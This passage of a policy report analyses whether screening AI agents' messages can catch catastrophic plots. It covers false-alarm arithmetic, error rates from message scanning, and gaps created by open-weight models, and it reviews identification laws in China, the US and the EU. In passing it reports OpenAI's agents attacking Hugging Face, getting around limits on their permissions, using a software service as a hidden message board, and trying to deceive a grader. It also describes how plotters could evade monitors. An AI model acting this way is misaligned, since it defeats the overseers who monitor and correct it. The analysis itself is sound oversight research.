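But the two checks may share their mistakes. They have often learned from similar examples and read the same words, so a biology teacher's question about a toxin may alarm both. Suppose that 10 percent of the first check's false alarms get past the second:

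| Screening | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 million | 9.9 | About 210,000 |
| Two independent checks | 10,000 | 9.8 | About 210 |
| Two checks that share mistakes | 1 million | 9.8 to 9.9 | About 21,000 |

The checks in the last row could have the same individual error rates as those in the row above. An operator that tested each check separately and multiplied their error rates would hire 210 people, a hundredth of the staff it needed.

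In Anthropic's trial, the second stage would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the first stage flagged. At that ratio, the 10 million false alarms would fall to about 91,000, enough work for 1,900 reviewers. The comparison is rough because many of the first stage's alarms were probably easy to dismiss.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. One might scan the text of a DNA order while the other checks whether the buyer is a registered laboratory. The teacher's question would set off only the first check.

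### Published error rates from message scanning

Companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse material already screen on this scale. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives their error figures for the EU:

| Company | Flags that were wrong, 2023 | Flags that were wrong, 2024 | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
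| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | A human reviewer did not confirm the flag |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | The company reversed its decision after an appeal |
| Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers | 20% | 13% | Moderators took no action |

These figures are shares of flags, so they correspond to 1 − *P*, not to the false-positive rate *f*. They also measure different things. Meta's figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. In 2024, users appealed about 76,900 decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800 (2.3 percent).

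Google's result is good mainly because its figures cover hash-matching, which compares images with the fingerprints of known abuse images. According to the European Commission, tests of PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool of this kind, suggest a false-positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion. With 10 billion messages a day, that would mean at most one false alarm every five days. But hash-matching finds only copies of listed material, and no fingerprint exists for an attack that has not happened yet.

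Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust for sexual purposes, is a closer comparison, because a program has to infer it from a conversation. Yubo's moderators confirmed 87 percent of the cases its software flagged in 2024. This is far better than one in a million, but grooming is presumably much more common on an app for teenagers than catastrophic plots are in ordinary traffic. A company can also improve its precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, but it then misses more of the others. Yubo's figures do not show how many it missed.

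Base rates elsewhere are much lower. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items of abuse material among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 per million. LinkedIn found one such image among more than 24 million images and videos from the EU. The true rates are higher by an unknown amount, because the companies counted only what they found.

Even official readers can confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The European Commission cites a claim by Thorn, which makes detection software, that its classifier can reach 99 percent precision, and equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the two figures are compatible only if at least 9 percent of the screened images are abuse material. At the prevalence Microsoft found, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 370 false alarms for every real one.

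### What reaches the police

Companies send what they find to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to police in other countries. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. Only 106,353, or 52 percent, concerned a possible crime under German law, according to a 2025 joint press release from the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (UBSKM).

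Most of the reports in 2025 were irrelevant to criminal law, according to Security.NL's *Duitse politie*, which cites Patrick Breyer's estimate of 113,000 irrelevant reports. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning. The BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* puts the number of relevant reports at more than 100,000.

Breyer calls the irrelevant reports false alarms, but not all of them are scanning errors. A company may correctly detect a picture that breaks its own rules or US law but is legal in Germany, and NCMEC also passes on reports from the public. The reason for a report may matter little to someone whose private photograph a police officer has opened.

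More reports do not necessarily lead to more investigations. Danish police received 7,556 reports in 2022 and 10,918 in 2024, but the number of cases they opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. The European Commission does not explain the fall, but it reports that in 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to clear reports they had not prioritised, some dating from 2018. A backlog like this would make screening useless for stopping an attack in time.

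### Drivers with suspicious routes

American police use cameras that read number plates. Greenwood (2026) points out in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that these cameras have legitimate uses, such as finding stolen cars. Comparing a plate with a list of stolen cars is much like hash-matching. Newer software also looks for unusual travel patterns, which is closer to looking for a plot.

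The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) report *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026) collects cases of drivers whom police stopped because AI flagged their driving patterns. In September 2025, an officer pulled Grace Knowles over during a road trip from New Orleans to Florida, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. By her account, he later told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. He had doubted she had been in New Orleans because the system had no record of her car there, and he relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* notes that the ACLU has not identified the software.

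In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border and returned the next day. Acting on a tip from federal agents, a county deputy stopped him, held him for 76 minutes and searched his truck, but found nothing. Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* reports that a jury found the county liable in September 2026 and awarded Schott $76. His lawyers say the county made the same kind of stop on thousands of drivers over four years.

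Stanley expects the algorithms to catch far more innocent people than wrongdoers, according to *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* in Tom's Hardware. That is likely if few drivers are smugglers, but the cases he describes cannot establish an error rate. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports only conflicting impressions. After a search of Schott's truck found nothing, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former Border Patrol agent claimed that his programme found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successes that depended on patterns alone.

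The police also conceal the information needed to count false alarms and use them to correct the software. When an officer gives a traffic offence as the reason for a stop and the search finds nothing, the record need not mention the software's mistake. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details.

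A false alarm can cost an innocent driver far more than it costs to review. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who delivered parcels for a small Texas company, was carrying customers' cash when police stopped him at the Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

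Some false alarms also put people in physical danger because armed police respond to them. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that represented Schott, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving plate readers led police to stop innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at someone before realising the mistake. None of these cases involved a judgement that someone's route was suspicious.

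Two independent checks would still leave 10,000 false alarms a day. If each led to a stop as long as Schott's, the public would lose about 12,700 hours a day. Reviewing the alarms would take about 1,700 hours.

### Alarm fatigue and automated review

People who deal with many false alarms tend to pay less attention to later ones, an effect known as alarm fatigue. With two independent checks and 210 reviewers, each reviewer would see a real danger about once a month. If the checks made the same mistakes and the operator hired 21,000 reviewers, each would see one about every nine years. In that case, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 99.999 percent of the time.

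An operator could keep reviewers alert by adding test alarms whose correct answers it already knows. This would also reveal who was dismissing alarms unread. But the tests take up reviewers' time, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

Alternatively, an AI system could review the alarms first. Suppose it dismisses 95 percent of the million false alarms but also 5 percent of the real ones. About 50,000 false alarms would remain, and the operator would need about 1,000 human reviewers instead of 21,000. However, the AI system would dismiss a real alarm about every two days.

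Auditing the AI's decisions would not reliably reveal these losses. Checking a random 1 percent of the dismissed alarms would mean reading 9,500 a day, which would take another 200 reviewers. They would find a wrongly dismissed alarm about once every 200 days.

An AI reviewer may share the screen's mistakes, especially if both use the same model, and it can make its own, as the AI analysts did in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Its summary may save a human reviewer time, but a human who reads only the summary and not the original messages is not an independent check.

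Automated systems can also send accusations that nobody has checked. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The police had evidently not examined the videos, and the BKA admitted the error only after journalists asked about it.

### Cheaper responses to an alarm

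Defenders of screening can reply that an alarm does not have to lead to a police stop. If the laboratory's purchasing agent orders a suspicious DNA fragment, the gateway can hold the order for a minute while another program checks it. If doubts remain, the gateway can request confirmation from the laboratory manager before passing the order to a reviewer. Suspending the agent or calling the police would require much stronger evidence.

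With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an agent that sends 200 harmless messages during a task has an 18 percent chance of at least one delay, if the errors are independent. A one-minute wait for a shipment of gloves hardly affects a laboratory. The agent can continue with other work, and it does not feel humiliated or frightened the way a person might during questioning.

A response is worthwhile if *PH* > (1 − *P*)*C*, where *P* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* is the average harm the response prevents when the alarm is real, and *C* is the harm it causes when the alarm is false. After two independent checks, there are about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so *H* must be more than about 1,000 times *C*. A short delay could easily meet this condition. Questioning people might also meet it if that prevented many deaths, on average, for each real alarm.

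But a society would not plausibly face ten such catastrophes a day. If the screen caught one a year and still raised 10,000 false alarms a day, it would raise 3.65 million false alarms for each real one. Delays might still be justified, but questioning millions of people would be much harder to defend.

Delays can also be harmful. An agent that dispatches ambulances or responds to a power failure may be unable to wait even a minute, and holding one message can stop many other agents that are waiting for the result. Asking the principal for confirmation also moves some of the reviewing to them, and they may tire of such requests and approve everything. A request for confirmation can catch a hijacked agent, but a principal who is planning an attack will confirm the order and learn that the screen flagged it.

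The argument is weakest for scope 4, which covers messages between people, because holding a private message affects someone's speech even if no officer ever visits the sender.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

An operator can measure the false-positive rate quite precisely. Almost all the traffic is harmless, so the rate is close to the number of flags divided by the number of messages. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because calculating it requires knowing how many dangerous messages the screen missed.

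Reading a random sample of unflagged messages would not show how well a screen detects dangerous ones. In the example with one check, a screen with 99 percent sensitivity misses one dangerous message per 100 billion messages screened, while a screen with 50 percent sensitivity misses one per 2 billion. An auditor who read a million unflagged messages would almost certainly find nothing dangerous in either case.

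The operator could instead test the screen on known dangerous messages. To be 95 percent confident that sensitivity is at least 99 percent, it would need about 300 independent examples, and the screen would have to catch every one (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05). The examples would also have to be representative of real attacks. Fewer than 300 cases of AI agents plotting a catastrophe are known, so most of the examples would have to be invented. A screen could catch all of these and still miss a real attacker whose methods differed from those in the test.

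## What a screening system would not see

Tests on known or invented plots measure only how well a screening system classifies the messages it receives. Many messages would never reach it, and people planning serious harm have the strongest reason to keep theirs out of it.

### Where messages escape

Open-weight models on private hardware are the hardest gap to close. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where no provider can see it. Safeguards barely impeded AISI's hacking tests on two recent open-weight models.

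An agent can also escape notice by never registering. If its principal rents a closed model, the provider can still read the traffic, but the operators of the shops and websites the agent visits will not know whose agent it is. MCP and A2A are voluntary, so an agent does not have to use a channel that a gateway can read.

Some states will not take part. If two agents plan something inside a country that does not screen, other countries see only the messages that cross the border, and that country's government may be the one plotting. Even participating states may leave gaps. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

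Unofficial channels can exist even on a company's own network. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned a software service into a message board. People can also pass a plan from one agent to another through an encrypted phone app. An innocent-looking message may have a meaning that only its recipient understands.

Finally, some plans need no messages at all. A plot that once required a chemist, a programmer and a buyer to write to one another may require only one AI system with all three skills. The provider may be able to read the system's written reasoning, but not if the system runs on a private computer. Screening for coordination will therefore find less as individual systems become more capable.

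### How far open-weight models trail

A plotter who moves to a private model gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how much by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

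Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other estimates come from CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the research group's measurements. Most of them show a longer lag:

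| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

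The lag may grow to as much as nine months, according to an estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, because Chinese companies are finding it harder to get advanced chips and to train their models on the answers of American models.

Most people also can't run the best open-weight models at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which lists 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on a general index, which puts it much more than four months behind. But smaller models improve quickly too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year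 earlier or less.

For any particular attack, the lag matters less than whether open-weight models can already carry it out. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Researchers also found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

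### Covering traffic and covering plots

The chance that a screen catches a plot is

*P*(caught) = *c* × *s*,

where *c* is the chance that the plot's messages pass through the screen and *s* is the screen's sensitivity. The share of all traffic that the system covers is a good estimate of *c* only if plotters use AI in the same way as everyone else.

Suppose a system covers 95 percent of agent traffic, its sensitivity is 80 percent, and 100 groups are each planning an attack. If they use the same services as everyone else, the system screens messages from 95 of the groups and catches 76. If 45 of those 95 then move to private models, the system screens only half of the 100 groups and catches 40. It still covers 95 percent of all traffic, because the 45 groups send a negligible share of it.

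Even a classifier with perfect sensitivity would catch only 50 of the 100 groups. Signing up more honest companies would increase the share of traffic screened, but the screen wouldn't catch any more plots.

Whether catching 40 percent is good enough depends on the danger. It would be valuable against fraud, since each case caught prevents a separate loss. But Bostrom's argument concerns attacks where even one success could be catastrophic. If there are five independent attempts, a screen that has a 76 percent chance of catching each one has a 25 percent chance of stopping them all. If the chance of catching each one is 40 percent, the chance of stopping them all falls to 1 percent.

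### Who would leave

People have typed threats into ChatGPT and Claude, and a hacking group used Claude for espionage even though Anthropic monitors it. These cases suggest that some offenders are careless enough to keep using a screened system, but they can't show whether most are, because they include only offenders who were discovered.

If the reply is right, displacement does less damage than the simple calculation suggests, because the plotters who leave are those the screen was more likely to miss anyway. Suppose that 50 of the 95 covered groups are careless and 45 are careful, and that the screen catches 47 of the careless groups and 29 of the careful ones:

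| Who moves to private models | Groups covered | Groups caught | Sensitivity among covered groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 76 | 80% |
| 45 typical groups | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| The 45 careful groups | 50 | 47 | 94% |

In the last case, the screen's measured sensitivity rises from 80 to 94 percent while the number of undetected groups rises from 24 to 53. An operator that looked only at its own traffic would think the system had improved.

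Defenders also point out that large operations need rented computing power. The hardware requirements of the best open-weight models support this, and cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents dozens of advanced chips. Smaller operations would be harder to notice, because an attacker who needs only one competent agent would look like any other small customer. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested.

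Services could refuse unregistered traffic. This is practical for a bank or a DNA supplier, which already has reasons to ask who its customers are, but not for an ordinary website, because most people's requests are also unsigned. Refusing traffic also does nothing about planning before the agent contacts any service.

The last reply is that deterrence works without full coverage. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, apply this idea to DNA orders. By 2030, they want more than 80 percent of companies that supply synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a would-be attacker can't easily find out which companies might let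 an order through.

If 80 percent of suppliers screen and each catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, an order to a randomly chosen supplier has a 72 percent chance of being caught. The chance falls to zero if the buyer knows which suppliers do not screen and orders from one of them. The gaps therefore have to stay secret, but the existence of screening should be public. Greg Sadler, who runs the campaign group Good Ancestors, argues in EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026) that screening deters wrongdoers only if they know about it.

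People who run an open-weight model on their own computer know that no provider is reading their messages, so the possibility of screening does not deter them. Screening also deters only attackers who would rather give up than be caught. OpenAI's agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, and many responded by looking for ways to deceive it.

### Checking DNA orders, chips and payments

A government could instead check the things a plot needs. A plotter can move a conversation to a private computer, but still has to get DNA, money or large numbers of chips from someone else. A check on a DNA order works whichever model was used to plan the purchase, and even if the planning involved no messages.

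Such checks also raise far fewer false alarms. If a country's suppliers received 100,000 DNA orders a day (an illustrative figure), a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 100 false alarms, enough work for about two reviewers, compared with 10 million from screening every message at the same rate. Suppliers would also examine only what customers buy rather than everything they tell a chatbot.

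DNA screening is still far from complete, however. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA supplier that checks its orders, describes the industry's voluntary arrangement as "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win the order. Most systems compare orders with known pathogens and toxins, and he warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but remains dangerous. Purchases split among several suppliers also remain hard to recognise.

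To address the problem of redesigned sequences, the US government's standard was due to require suppliers, from October 13, 2026, to look for dangerous functions as well as resemblance to a listed threat. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says that the government's new screening policy covers only federally funded science. NTI wants Congress to extend coverage to the rest. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers could adopt American rules even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market.

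Checks by DNA suppliers could complement the screening of conversations, but they would add much less if the people careful enough to avoid the screen could avoid the checks too. Suppose all 100 groups in the earlier example need DNA, and the screen catches 47 of them. If suppliers stop 72 percent of the remaining 53, the total rises to about 85. If the 50 groups outside the screen's coverage know which supplier does not check and buy from it, the total is only about 49.

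*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controls on AI chips like those on enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records might be exempt from licensing, but they would still have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering, and would verify the disposal of obsolete chips. The chips could also report their own location.

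Hendrycks and colleagues base this on a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance. That is a good reason to expect chip controls to slow the training of new models, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop someone from using a model that is already public, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Experience with export controls supports part of the proposal. Data centres elsewhere in Asia rented computing power to Chinese companies, so an inspector who only counted chips could have found them all where their owners had declared them while a restricted customer used them from abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, delayed its releases after the United States tightened its rules on such rentals. DeepSeek is trying to switch to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.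 This is displacement again, but with a large loss of performance, since Huawei's next chip performs about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's, according to published specifications.

Payment checks could cover more kinds of plot, because most plots cost money. But a payment record usually shows who paid whom and how much, not what the buyer intends, and most things a plotter buys are ordinary. Checking every payment would bring back the problem of false alarms. Checking only payments to a short list of sensitive suppliers would be more practical, but those suppliers can already examine the orders themselves.

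None of these three checks would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The agents needed no DNA, found leaked credentials online rather than buying them, and ran on computing power that OpenAI was entitled to use. Many cyberattacks need little more than a computer and a network connection, so the targets' own defences matter more. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack.

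## Laws and standards that require agents to be identified or logged

Many of these gaps exist because identification and logging are mostly voluntary. In 2026 governments began writing rules that could change this, but few of the rules are binding yet, and their main aims are consumer protection, commerce and security inside organisations.

These texts differ in legal force, and only binding rules carry penalties of their own. Guidance sets out what a government wants officials and companies to do. A voluntary standard describes how to do something, and a company can ignore it unless a contract or regulation makes it compulsory.

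### China's guidelines on agents

On May 8, 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the guidelines cover systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. That definition is broad enough to include the university laboratory's purchasing agent.

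Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the Chinese guidelines. Under the guidelines, officials should "explore" agent registration platforms, which would manage agents' digital identities and let users look up what each agent can do. The platforms would also record each agent's developer, how it is deployed, which protocols it uses and any compliance certificates it has. The passage on registration does not specify whether there would be one national platform or several, whether registration would be compulsory, or who could see the records.

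The guidelines also suggest using blockchain, a shared, tamper-evident record, to make agents' behaviour traceable in important settings. For sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. Everyday and office uses would depend mainly on self-assessment and rules set by the platforms that distribute agents. The sections on registration and traceability are guidance, with no deadlines or penalties, but the guidelines also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

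The guidelines come closer to screening than any of the Western texts. They call for tools that detect abnormal behaviour, and for people and machines to review, intercept and block what agents do. One stated purpose is to prevent automated attacks and online fraud.

Catastrophic risk is not the main concern. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions or shut it down. OpenAI's agents got around several such limits in the attack on Hugging Face two months later, which is evidence against relying on them.

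### Identity codes and the plan for 2026 to 2030

China's market regulator followed on June 26 with a national standard for connecting agents, as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Its seven parts range from the overall architecture to identity codes and tool use. State television described the aim as a unified identity system for all AI agents and said companies would be able to plug in standard components and bring products to market faster.

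Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones. Cao calls this standard a guideline and mentions no penalty, so it is probably a recommended one. If so, agents are not legally required to have a code, though a regulator could later make the code a condition of doing business.

China's digital strategy for 2026 to 2030 calls for further standards on agent identifiers. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the strategy does not yet prescribe how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority to act for somebody. Until it does, a supplier that receives an order from a laboratory's agent cannot rely on the agent's identifier to confirm who sent the order or whether the laboratory approved it.

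Such a system might have to identify a very large number of agents. The strategy aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and new kinds of smart device by 2030, up from 40 percent in 2025, but it does not explain how officials calculate these figures.

The strategy also promotes China's national online identity service for people, which Biometric Update treats as a separate initiative. If the government linked that service to agents' codes, an agent's code could lead directly to a named person. This would help investigators but also make political misuse easier.

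Binding rules on agents may follow. The strategy promises a broader AI law and specific rules for agents, and PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster progress on AI legislation. The more general Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to assist the police and state security agencies. A company that runs agents on a Chinese network would have to comply, but an ordinary network log would not necessarily show which agent acted or for whom.

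### A US registry for consumers' agents

Three bills before the US Congress would require or encourage some form of identification or logging. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Warner cited the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but he had released a draft three weeks earlier. The bill is mainly about shopping and managing online accounts. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes it as consumer protection that also aims to increase competition. For example, an Amazon customer could choose an independent agent instead of having to use Amazon's own.

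The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require large platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, to provide an interface for such agents. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the interface. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the rules, and it or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days.

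The draft requires providers to register, so the FTC's list might include the company behind a million agents without listing the agents or their principals. But the draft also counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so someone running an agent on an open-weight model at home would have to register before the agent could use a large platform's interface.

Each agent would have to keep real-time records of what it did for the user and show them to the user on request. The draft exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects a shopper's privacy but would also let someone planning harm erase the evidence. The FTC would have its usual powers to investigate, but the draft gives it no continuous access to the records.

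The bill might make suspicious agents easier to trace but harder to block. Platforms could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered or if it had repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. They could also set security standards against threats to the platform or users' data. A single order that endangered someone else might not meet any of these conditions. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to explain its decision to the FTC, which could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary.

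The FTC could remove a provider from the register and seek fines, with each affected user counting as a separate violation. The maximum fine for violating an FTC rule is currently a little over $50,000, so a breach that affected 1,000 users could in principle cost more than $50 million. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and use a platform as if they were the user. A provider could build that kind of agent to avoid registration.

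### Disclosure by crawlers and other bots

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) would cover more kinds of software but require less of it. It defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and specifically includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that does not disclose its identity and purpose to the site before accessing it.

The bill would make it illegal to deploy an undisclosed bot only if doing so was reasonably likely to disrupt or strain a website or other online service, or to hurt its business. A separate clause would forbid intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". An unidentified agent that placed a single order with a DNA supplier would probably not violate the first rule, but it might violate the second if its operator had deliberately made it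 look human.

The disclosure would be weak evidence. It would include an accurate User-Agent string, which is a typed name that any program can fake, but the bill does not require a signature. The FTC could not add that requirement later because it would have no power to issue regulations under the bill. Only the site would receive the disclosure, and nobody would have to keep it. The FTC or a state could sue, and the FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation.

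The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), a narrower bill that the legislature has passed, would protect news sites. A crawler, again including an AI agent, would have to disclose its name, its version, the company behind it and every purpose for which the content could be used. The state attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation that harmed a news site.

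This bill also includes a way to trace bots that do not identify themselves. Before filing a lawsuit, a news company could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering an internet provider to preserve relevant evidence and disclose any information it had that could identify the alleged violator. This might help trace a person who runs an agent at home, whom no AI company could identify. The method would work only after somebody noticed the bot's visit, and an internet provider can identify the subscriber but not necessarily the person who instructed the agent.

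The headline of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) is premature, because the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. The law firm Clark Hill (2026) expected her to wait until after the November election and, if re-elected, to have the text changed before signing. No news of a signature or veto had appeared by early December.

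The binding state laws closest to these bills concern conversations with people. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, will prohibit companion chatbots from suggesting to children that the chatbots are real people, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Violations could lead to damages or the chatbot being shut down. Neither law creates a register of agents or a log of what they do.

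### Inventories and logs inside organisations

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced in September, is the US bill most relevant to what happened at OpenAI. It would give NIST, the US standards agency, a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, according to Sabin (2026) in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of the agents' actions. They would also verify who built and operates each agent, with more evidence than the vendor's word, according to the Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*.

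The records would stay with the organisation, and the standards would be voluntary for most companies. The US cybersecurity agency would work to ensure that civilian federal agencies applied them, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A bidder that did not comply might lose business, but Sabin mentions no fine.

An inventory would help a company notice agents it had forgotten or never approved. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had started those agents itself and its staff already knew in June that the agents were probing the network.

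None of the three federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI AGENT Act went to the Senate commerce committee, and the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act went to the US House energy and commerce committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse unless a member reintroduces it. Sabin noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress and that US officials were urging other countries to regulate AI lightly.

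### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Its definition of an AI system covers agents because it includes software with varying levels of autonomy, although the Act does not use the term "AI agent".

The logging duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, border control and the operation of critical infrastructure. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout each system's lifetime. Both the developer and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can demand to see them. The duty would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not the laboratory's purchasing agent.

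For a high-risk agent, the Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not specify that the log must contain every tool call or message to another agent. A company might comply by recording each decision about an applicant, which would not reveal what the agent had said to other agents.

The disclosure duty covers more systems but only some of their messages. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry a machine-readable mark. An agent that telephones the laboratory manager must say that it is an AI. But it does not have to identify itself when it sends a request to a database or another company's agent, because no person is on the other end. The duty to inform people also does not require the agent to name its principal.

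A company that breaches either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The disclosure duty and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies may therefore not have to keep these logs before the end of 2027. The proposal did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

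### The scope of each regime

None of these regimes exactly matches one of the four scopes, so the table gives the closest.

| Regime | Closest scope | Who would see the records or disclosures | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's May guidelines | 2, with elements of 3 | Not specified for the registration platforms | Guidance |
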